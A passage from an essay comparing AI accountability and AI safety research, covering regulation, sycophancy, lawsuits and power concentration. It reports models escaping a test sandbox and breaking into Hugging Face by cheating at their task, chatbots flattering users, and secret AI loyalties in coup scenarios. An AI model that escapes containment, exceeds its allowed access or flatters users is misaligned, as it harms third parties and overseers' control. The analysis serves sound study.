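| State a model's intended uses | California, EU code | Accountability's model cards |
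| Summarise the training data | EU AI Act | Accountability's datasheets, and copyright law |
| Use outside evaluators | EU code, with exceptions; California requires only disclosure of their role | Audits in older industries, which accountability researchers adapted to AI |
| Report serious incidents | California, New York, EU | Aviation and computer security, then accountability's incident database |
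| Protect models from theft | California, New York, EU code | Computer security |
| Protect employees who report dangers | California, EU code | Employment law |

Safety research supplied most of the duties that apply only to the largest developers, and accountability research supplied much of the documentation. The laws are also changing how companies describe their own policies. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with the rules in California and Europe (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework says that the older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophe differently and may go further than the law requires. A promise made only in the older document may therefore be easier for OpenAI to drop.

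Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission is therefore something close to Bovens's forum, since it can use these powers without the developer's consent.

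### What people harmed by a system still lack

Suppose an employer uses a frontier model to sort job applications, and the model wrongly rejects a woman because of gaps in her work history. Her case falls far below the threshold for catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's legal framework uses similar figures, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to tell her that a model rejected her, and it gives her no way to appeal or claim compensation.

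The European code comes closer, because the serious incidents it covers include serious harm to fundamental rights. A pattern of discrimination might qualify, but the developer would report it to the Commission and national authorities, and the code does not require it to tell the applicants. Another part of the AI Act, which covers high-risk uses such as hiring, gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. The employer must provide that explanation, but may know very little about how the model works.

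She could still sue under ordinary discrimination law if she found out what had happened and could prove it. A new European directive on defective products, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software and makes it easier for injured people to obtain evidence. It provides compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a lost job offer. In 2022 the Commission proposed another directive that would have helped people obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems in a wider range of claims. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

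## What did accountability researchers miss?

### What "Stochastic Parrots" warned about

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the paper that led to Gebru's exit from Google, was mainly about the size of language models. In 2019 BERT had 340 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. By early 2021 Switch-C had about 1.6 trillion, more than 4,600 times as many. Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked what the downsides of this growth would be and whether anyone needed it.

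"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" began with the energy and money needed to train large language models. It cited estimates that training BERT once took about as much energy as a flight across America, and that an automated search for a better translation model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. The larger figure is a poor guide to ordinary training because it comes from an unusual procedure that tries out many designs. But the paper was right that rising costs would shut people out, including universities.

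Their warnings about training data have held up best. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67% of American Reddit users were men. Engineers cleaned another large collection by deleting every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual. That removed pornography, but probably also much of what gay and transgender people had written about their own lives. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could document. Companies collected more than they documented, and outsiders still can't check what most frontier models were trained on. Gebru repeated the complaint five years later in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), saying that the internet "represents hegemonic views".

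They also worried about readers, who look for a speaker's intentions in any fluent text because that is how people understand one another. Israeli police once arrested a Palestinian man after a program translated his Arabic "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". Bender and colleagues expected such mistakes to be even harder to notice in longer, more fluent passages.

This warning held up too. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the harm from flattering chatbots, including what people call "AI psychosis", took most observers by surprise. "Stochastic Parrots" had given its readers some reason to expect it.

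### Meaning and competence

The title compares language models to parrots because they learn from text alone and never encounter the things the words refer to or the intentions of the people who wrote them. Bender and colleagues concluded that "no actual language understanding is taking place" and that readers supply whatever meaning they find in the output. They had some experimental support, since models that had scored well on comprehension tests did worse once researchers removed accidental clues from the questions.

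Many readers also took the phrase as a forecast that such models would remain unreliable imitators. The paper encourages this reading by describing a model as "haphazardly stitching together" pieces of language from its training data. But the forecast doesn't follow from the claim about meaning, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without understanding what a king was.

The forecast has failed. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Frontier models also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and sometimes much larger ones. In "Rewriting Bun in Rust" (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes translating about 535,000 lines of code into the programming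 language Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude.

Given this evidence, it is unreasonable to claim that a system built on predicting text can only remix what it has read. The evidence doesn't settle whether the model that answered Erdős's question understood anything about points or planes, because a proof is valid whether or not its author understands it.

"Stochastic Parrots" defined a language model as a system trained to predict text. Today's models also learn from people's ratings and from whether their code runs, so a defender could fairly reply that the paper was about a different kind of system. But the later training starts from the same kind of large model that Bender and colleagues feared was leading research "down the garden path".

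Two of their smaller forecasts have a mixed record. They doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain models often enough to keep up with changes in language, such as those brought by Black Lives Matter. Developers now release new models several times a year, and many models can look things up online, so cost has been less of an obstacle than they expected. They also thought automatic captions might never be good enough to replace human ones, but did not explain what would stop the technology from improving.

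### What people could have known in 2021

A field has missed something only if evidence or warnings existed at the time. In 2021, doubt about fast progress was respectable well beyond accountability research. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), published the year before ChatGPT appeared, listed "conversational companions" among the long-promised technologies that had turned out much harder to build than people expected.

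Some of the evidence on the other side, though, is in "Stochastic Parrots". Bender and colleagues reported that language models had kept improving as they grew, and expected companies to keep enlarging them as long as that continued. Also in 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster in the AI safety community, published a description of what AI would look like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most things, call his technical predictions "eerily accurate", although his predictions about society did much worse.

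Bender and colleagues saw the trend, argued against it, and gave little thought to what would happen if it succeeded, though it would be unfair to blame them for not predicting the results of 2026. Their paper considers people who might ask a model for "dangerous knowledge", but its example is advice on avoiding tax. It adds that these users would know the answers were not credible and would treat them only as clues for a further search, but it does not discuss what would follow if the answers were right.

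### Whether a system works at all

The next year, *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed that the field start by asking whether any deployed system works. Raji and colleagues thought that companies, regulators and many accountability researchers had skipped this question. Auditors of hiring software, for instance, checked whether it selected people from different groups at similar rates but seldom checked whether it could identify good employees. Raji and colleagues borrowed Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for what critics do when they believe a product's advertising and then warn about how powerful the product is.

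"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" selects 283 incidents from a database of more than 800. In each of them, dated from 2012 to 2021, the technology itself had failed. The paper sorts these failures into four kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | Software meant to detect "criminality" from a person's appearance | No plausible link exists between a face and a tendency to commit crimes |
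| Engineering failure | Idaho's formula for assistance to people with disabilities | The state threw out two thirds of its records as faulty and built the formula on the rest |
| Failure after release | Google's answer to a search about what to do during a seizure | A language model missed a "not" and listed things to avoid |
| Communication failure | Facial recognition that Amazon sold to police | At the default setting it matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots, and Amazon then said police should use a stricter one |

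This approach served the people such products had harmed. Michigan's MIDAS program wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases as unemployment benefit fraud. It accused Brian Russell, a father of two young children, who had to file for bankruptcy. The state took two years to clear him. Equalizing error rates across racial groups would not have helped him.

It also pointed to existing laws. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a misleading claim about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive anyone. And if a product doesn't work, nobody has to weigh its benefits against its harms before taking it off the market.

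But Raji and colleagues used the same reasoning to set aside loss of control. They called the worry "extremely premature", because anyone who fears that AI will work too well must first assume that it works. This was a reasonable description of what public agencies were buying in 2022, but the argument had a gap that was visible at the time, because a system can be bad at what its makers want and very good at something else. The evolved circuit passed the test for a clock by picking up a neighbouring computer's signals, though it was useless as a clock. Amodei and colleagues had made that kind of failure a research problem in 2016.

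Accountability researchers studied some systems that worked, such as accurate face-matching, but the danger in those cases comes from the system's owner. They had very little to offer on software whose capabilities might endanger people against its owner's wishes.

### The models that left their test environment

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when the models escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Perrigo reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026) that no employee directed the attack and none knew about it for several days. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into real systems during tests.

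Only a working product could have done this. Yet the incident also fits one of Raji and colleagues' categories, since they count missing safety features as an engineering failure. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had "not gone rogue" but had cheated at its task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* gives a similar view. It explains that the company first saw a security problem and later concluded that the models had used "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". The circuit had cheated in a similar way, but this time the cheating affected a real company.

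Accountability researchers and their allies have been most useful on who let the Hugging Face breach happen. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation run. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives nobody was monitoring the tests properly. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly so the models could be released on time.

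Gebru's objection to the word "rogue" applies to official inquiries too. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour may end up building OpenAI's defence. It lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, several state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that Raji and colleagues had recommended for dealing with products that don't work.

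All this is strong evidence of carelessness at OpenAI, but it doesn't support the older view that fear of capable AI is mostly hype. Some critics still hold that view. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complains that safety concerns "completely hijacked" public discussion in September, and describes the talk of escaping machines as a panic that matches the industry's utopian hype. Talk of superintelligence probably does mislead people, but public discussion of escaping machines was to be expected when a company's models had just escaped and attacked another company.

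The older view also had a practical drawback. Most of the field's tools depend on somebody using a product. Journalists can audit a risk score because a court has bought it, and New York's hiring law applies once an employer adopts a tool. According to OpenAI, the attack was mainly the work of a research model that it used only internally, and Constantin points out that Europe's rules may not cover such a model. Few people know more than accountability researchers about holding institutions to account. If they had taken capable models seriously earlier, they might have spent some of the previous five years working out what a company owes the public for systems it never releases.

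### Why reliability is a separate question

The sceptics were right about much of what companies sold. The start-up ScaleFactor advertised AI that could replace a small firm's accountants, while dozens of human accountants did most of the work. The MD Anderson cancer centre cancelled its contract for IBM's Watson after spending $62 million without results. Raji and colleagues collected such cases when few people in AI wanted to hear about them.

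A welfare office also can't learn much from a model's brilliant result in mathematics. A mathematician needs the model to succeed only once and can throw away every failed attempt, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. But the office has to decide every claim, and often nobody knows which decisions were wrong.

In 2015 the testing firm ETS used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take the English test for their UK visa. It marked 97% of 58,459 tests as suspicious, and the Home Office began cancelling visas without the expertise to check the results. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%, and even 1% would have meant nearly 600 wrong results. Appeals are supposed to catch such mistakes, but in Idaho the officials who heard appeals said they lacked the authority and expertise to question the formula.

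Current frontier models are far better than anything ETS had, but the gap between the two kinds of task may remain. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI has progressed rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, but see "a growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The result applies only to the models they tested, and they plan to repeat the work as models improve.

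### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor became known for *AI Snake Oil*, a 2024 book about AI that doesn't work. In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published their broader argument, *AI as Normal Technology*, which lets accountability researchers accept that AI is powerful without accepting the rest of the safety movement's views.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do it. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then build products with it, people and firms decide whether to use them, and whole industries reorganise around them. Each stage can only move so fast, so a sudden jump in what models can do doesn't necessarily cause a sudden change in society. They reject the idea of a rapid takeoff and consider the usual concept of "superintelligence" incoherent.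 They expect people to stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they want governments to concentrate on resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and recover from them.

*AI is not normal technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion, but says they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. It argues that the more important question is whether AI will change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

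The Hugging Face attack is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 guide, which said that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not while they develop it, and that this makes the speed of development less worrying. In the attack, an unreleased model did serious harm during development. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving a model tools and letting it run is already a kind of deployment, and that ordinary security would have stopped the attack. OpenAI did add stronger isolation and monitoring afterwards, which supports that reply. But if deployment starts inside the laboratory, the public can't wait for a release before looking for danger, and rushed development is a bigger problem than the guide suggested.

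Their view has shifted since, though they haven't given it up. In 2025 they wrote that their reasoning would hold even if AI began to improve its own abilities. In a keynote the following July, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, such as AI automating AI research. He added that he was not losing sleep over it. The exception is still a real concession, because many safety researchers expect that automation within a few years. In October he was still defending the normal-technology view on The Ezra Klein Show, in *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

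### The researchers who did look

Some accountability researchers had taken up frontier capabilities by then. Narayanan wrote a textbook on fairness with Hardt and Barocas, who organised the Montreal workshop, and now leads a Princeton team that studies how to evaluate AI agents. In November 2026, he and Kapoor announced a non-profit called STABL with Rishi Bommasani, a co-creator of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. One of STABL's main projects is to measure how close AI is to automating AI research. The three "expect AI capabilities to continue improving quickly", and they treat alignment as one defence among several.

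Rumman Chowdhury's mass test of chatbots and Shayne Longpre's campaign to protect outside testers also dealt with frontier models. Heidy Khlaaf started earlier, with the hazard analysis of Codex, which came out in the same year as "The Fallacy of AI Functionality". The questions about jobs in the Codex analysis mattered most if the model worked well. Other researchers in the field could have asked them too, without believing in superintelligence.

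## What did AI safety researchers miss?

### The careful company

AI safety researchers expected powerful AI long before most people did, and some decided to help build it. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said in 2011 that AI was the risk that worried him most this century. DeepMind's early investors included Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer who later co-founded the Future of Life Institute. According to Transformer, DeepMind gave people who wanted to make advanced AI safe more money, time and prestige than universities could offer.

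OpenAI began as a response to DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. In 2021 Dario Amodei and other OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic, which they hoped would be even more careful. Tallinn led its first big funding round, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for much of the safety field, also invested.

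Sam Altman wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind raise money and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. He may have been teasing a critic. But Houser notes that Altman's Twitter profile once read "eliezer yudkowsky fan fiction account", so he had at least been paying attention to Yudkowsky.

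"Racing to the Precipice" (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, was an early warning about this from within the field. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its precaution. The team with the highest score wins, and its level of precaution is the probability that its AI is safe.

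Suppose one team has a skill of 0.6 and its rival 0.5. If both take full precautions, the first team wins and there is no disaster. But the rival can win by cutting its precautions from 1 to 0.85, which creates a 15% chance of disaster. The first team can retake the lead by cutting its own to 0.9, and the rival can then cut again. How far they go depends on how much each would hate to see the other win. The outcome can be worse when there are more teams, or when the teams know more about one another's progress.

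A new company with careful founders may take more precautions than its rivals, but it also adds another competing team. Musk added one in March 2023, when he registered xAI a few weeks before signing the letter that called for a pause.

### Would the race have come anyway?

There is good evidence that these companies sped up AI development. Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-3, and several of Anthropic's future founders co-wrote the 2020 paper showing that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power. ChatGPT relied on the training method that Paul Christiano and colleagues had developed for safety. Google had kept its own chatbot, LaMDA, from general release. After ChatGPT's success, Google's managers declared a "code red", and the company released a public chatbot within four months.

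Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and held it back for safety research, but only until a competitor released a model. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed.

Defenders reply that the race would have happened anyway, led by less careful people. They are probably right that it would have happened. In December 2012, three years before OpenAI existed, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu were already bidding against each other for a tiny company Geoffrey Hinton had set up with two students. Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, when a university could still afford the handful of chips needed to train a model of that design. Christiano argued in 2023 that his own method had made little difference to the pace, partly because simpler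 training would have worked nearly as well.

It is harder to say how much the careful leaders have helped. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework. In February 2026 it refused a Pentagon demand to allow every lawful use of Claude, because it would not permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which a company with no interest in safety might have sold.

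But leaders' good intentions have also proved fragile. OpenAI's founders gave a non-profit board the power to dismiss the chief executive. When the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

We can't know how much these companies sped up or slowed down the race. From the evidence, I would put most of the blame on the field's inaction, since it had a model of the race but for years did little to restrain those in it. In December 2022 the researcher Katja Grace complained in "Let's Think About Slowing Down AI" that people worried about AI had mostly dismissed slowing it down without examining how anyone might do it. By then all three companies were at or near the front.

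### Safety research that makes a better product

Companies have an extra reason to like safety research that also makes their products more capable. Transformer uses "safety-washing" to describe leaders who warn that AI could be catastrophic and then say they must build it quickly, before worse people do. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides.

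Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use the word more narrowly, for presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety. They measured how easily this could happen:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chatbots on a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning.
2. They combined each chatbot's scores into one number, choosing the weights that best captured how the chatbots differed. This number accounted for about 71% of the variation.
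3. They ranked the chatbots by this number and by their scores on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

A correlation of 100% means the more capable chatbot always scored as safer, and −100% means it always scored as less safe. For comparison, scores on the maths sections of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, have a correlation of about 82%. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low.

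| What the benchmark is supposed to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Progress on supervising systems that know more than people | GPQA | 78% |
| Treating groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
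| Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general ability, so a company could raise those scores by training a larger model, without doing any safety work.

Tests of bias, which accountability researchers had long studied, mostly did not have this problem. One exception was the half of BBQ whose questions contain enough information to answer. That half is meant only as a check on the ambiguous half and has a correlation of 77%, but Google DeepMind had reported it as a safety result.

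A high correlation suggests only that a problem may shrink without specialist research, and that progress on it is weak evidence that a company is careful. The property can still matter, because someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine is better off if it repeats fewer falsehoods, whatever the reason. The chatbots in the study are also much weaker than today's.

Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, so the criticism came from inside the field. They blamed company publicity, researchers who describe ordinary work as safety work to win grants, and readers who assume that anything a famous safety team publishes is about safety.

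### Flattery

More capable chatbots flattered users more, which was a worse result than safetywashing. Safety researchers had already been studying this. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra warned of "sycophants", models that learn to win people's approval instead of helping them. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested for flattery by having a made-up user describe their views before asking a question. On philosophy questions, the largest models gave the answer that matched the user's views more than 90% of the time.

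In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, also mostly at Anthropic, found flattery in all five AI assistants they tested and traced it partly to how the assistants were trained. The people who rated answers sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, and the reward models trained on their ratings sometimes scored the flattering answer higher too.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. According to the account OpenAI published in May, results had looked good in the usual tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically measured flattery. Researchers had been publishing such tests for more than two years.

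Safety researchers deserve credit for finding sycophancy and much of its cause. They were mainly interested in it as an early form of a future problem, in which a capable model tells its overseers what they want to hear. Their experiments measured whether a model changed its answer to please someone, but not what months of agreement might do to a person who was lonely or losing touch with reality. Hardly any safety papers of the period included studies of people.

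There had also been warnings about people confiding in chatbots. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum was disturbed by how readily they did so with ELIZA, his very simple chatbot. In March 2023, a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot also named Eliza.

Many people might get a flattering answer from ChatGPT when it could do them the most harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their distress.

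### What the courts have decided

In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. They allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations with ChatGPT had become but did not end them, according to Fortune (2025). Their lawyer said the case would test whether OpenAI had rushed out a dangerous product "to try to win the AI race". OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can repeatedly recommend help and still continue a conversation it should have ended.

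According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026. The most important ruling so far came in May 2025, in a Florida mother's case against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than about the ideas it expressed. The parties then settled, so no jury heard the evidence.

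| Case | Main allegation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | The app caused a 14-year-old's death | Settled; case closed in October 2026 |
| Coordinated suits against OpenAI in California, including the Raines' | ChatGPT's design led people to harm themselves or others | 33 suits before one judge in December 2026 |
| Federal suit against OpenAI | ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and himself | In April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss or pause it |
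| Suits against OpenAI by Florida and eight other states | OpenAI misled the public about safety | Filed in June and October 2026; no ruling by late October |

The number of coordinated suits has grown quickly since February, when Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) explains that much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from the strict rules on defective products. The families' lawyers point to design choices. For example, Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* alleges that the company designed GPT-4o to mirror users' emotions and respond with affection and flattery.

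Lawsuits can be costly even without a verdict. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) cites legal, regulatory and operational "headwinds" and says the company will close the platform if nobody makes a suitable offer.

The states suing OpenAI cite its own safety promises against it. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints that the company put up a façade of safety, including a pledge of computing power for safety research that it did not keep. The complaints also cite the Hugging Face attack, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. State lawyers have put flattering chatbots and escaping models in the same case, though few researchers in either field had studied the two together.

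Perez and Sharma can fairly say that they published the cause of the flattery and could not force a company to act on it. The field as a whole has a weaker defence, because many safety researchers worked at these companies and helped write their release policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had tracked persuasion as a danger, though the concern was mass manipulation. The company dropped that category ten days before it released the flattering update.

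### Images made without consent

Safety researchers produced less work on sexualised images. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted nearly 15,000 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic, almost all of them showing women who had not consented. When safety researchers debated whether developers should release powerful models openly, they were thinking mostly of weapons and cyberattacks.

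In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI restricted the feature in January, after several governments intervened.

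Safety researchers' best excuse for missing this is that preventing it required no new research. Grok did what its users asked, and xAI could have made it refuse. But a model that does what its user wants can still harm somebody else, as a risk score can harm a defendant.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should judge all efforts to prevent harm from AI on their merits, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy, which the field has tended to treat as marginal. A researcher could still put extinction first, but would have to defend that choice by comparing the harms rather than defining the others as outside the field.

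### Whose terms?

In the 2023 editorial "AI safety on whose terms?", the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, argued that no group of experts, and especially not technologists, should decide alone which risks count and whose values a safe system should follow. Lazar calls their alternative "sociotechnical AI safety" in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*.

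If a model decides welfare claims, researchers taking a narrow technical approach would test whether it reliably follows the welfare office's rules. Lazar and Nelson would also ask who wrote the rules and what a claimant can do about a wrong decision.

That November, Lazar helped organise a Stanford workshop that brought safety researchers together with people who study fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). The university's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, a co-host, observed that much safety work leaves out community advocacy groups, though the participants had not settled what part these groups should play. Some accountability researchers distrusted the vocabulary of safety itself. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) objected that even Vice President Harris's broad definition, which included harm to individuals and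 communities, tied policy to "safe AI".

Khlaaf and West want the public to decide how much risk is acceptable. Safety researchers can reply that the public is badly placed to judge whether a model is hiding its abilities, and that consultation is slow when models change every few months. Both points are true of measuring a risk, but not of deciding how much risk to accept.

### The people who label the data

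The field also paid little attention to the workers its methods depended on. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had used an outsourcing firm, Sama, whose Kenyan workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. They read and labelled descriptions of child abuse, torture and suicide so that OpenAI could train a filter for toxic text. Some told Perrigo that the work had traumatised them.

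This was safety work, and it made ChatGPT less harmful to its users. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri had described the hidden workforce behind AI in their 2019 book *Ghost Work*, so the problem was already public. But safety researchers working on oversight mostly treated human judgement as scarce and studied how to get more from each hour of it. They seldom asked who was doing the judging or on what terms. Those terms matter even to someone who cares mainly about extinction, because an exhausted, badly paid rater is more likely to approve a bad answer.

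### The turn towards power

Most technical work in AI safety concerned machines that disobey their owners, even though an obedient machine can be just as useful to a tyrant. Some safety researchers did consider how AI could be used to gain or keep power. In 2018 several of them contributed to a long report on malicious uses of AI that covered government surveillance, and Allan Dafoe's research agenda of the same year discussed how AI might make a dictatorship hard to remove.

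In January 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues brought the subject much more attention with "Gradual Disempowerment". They argue that people could lose control without any AI seizing it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI can do the work, that need weakens, and people have less leverage when they strike, withhold taxes or refuse orders. Similarly, governments that can fund themselves from oil often listen less to their citizens. With AI, institutions might drift away from human interests even if every system did what its owner wanted.

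Three months later, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described a faster route in "AI-Enabled Coups". The head of a state or company might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to him, build in loyalties that nobody else could detect, or keep the most capable models for himself. Their remedies include sharing access to powerful models among several institutions and rules against secret loyalties, both of which accountability researchers could support.

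These arguments answer much of the complaint that the field ignored the people who own the machines, but they are still mostly theory. Oil states are only a loose comparison, since many other things affect how a government treats its people, and nobody has a good measure of how far a society has been disempowered.

The new work gives earlier accountability research uneven credit. "Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety" builds on Lazar and Nelson and on Selbst's work, and it finds considerable overlap between the two fields' goals. "Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the debate within AI safety, contrasting its argument with the sudden takeovers that safety researchers usually discuss. Yet accountability researchers already had cases in which people inside an institution had lost control to a program, such as the Idaho officials who felt unable to question the state's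 disability formula. That formula was far simpler than anything Kulveit and colleagues had in mind, but a researcher could interview the officials to find out how they had lost control.
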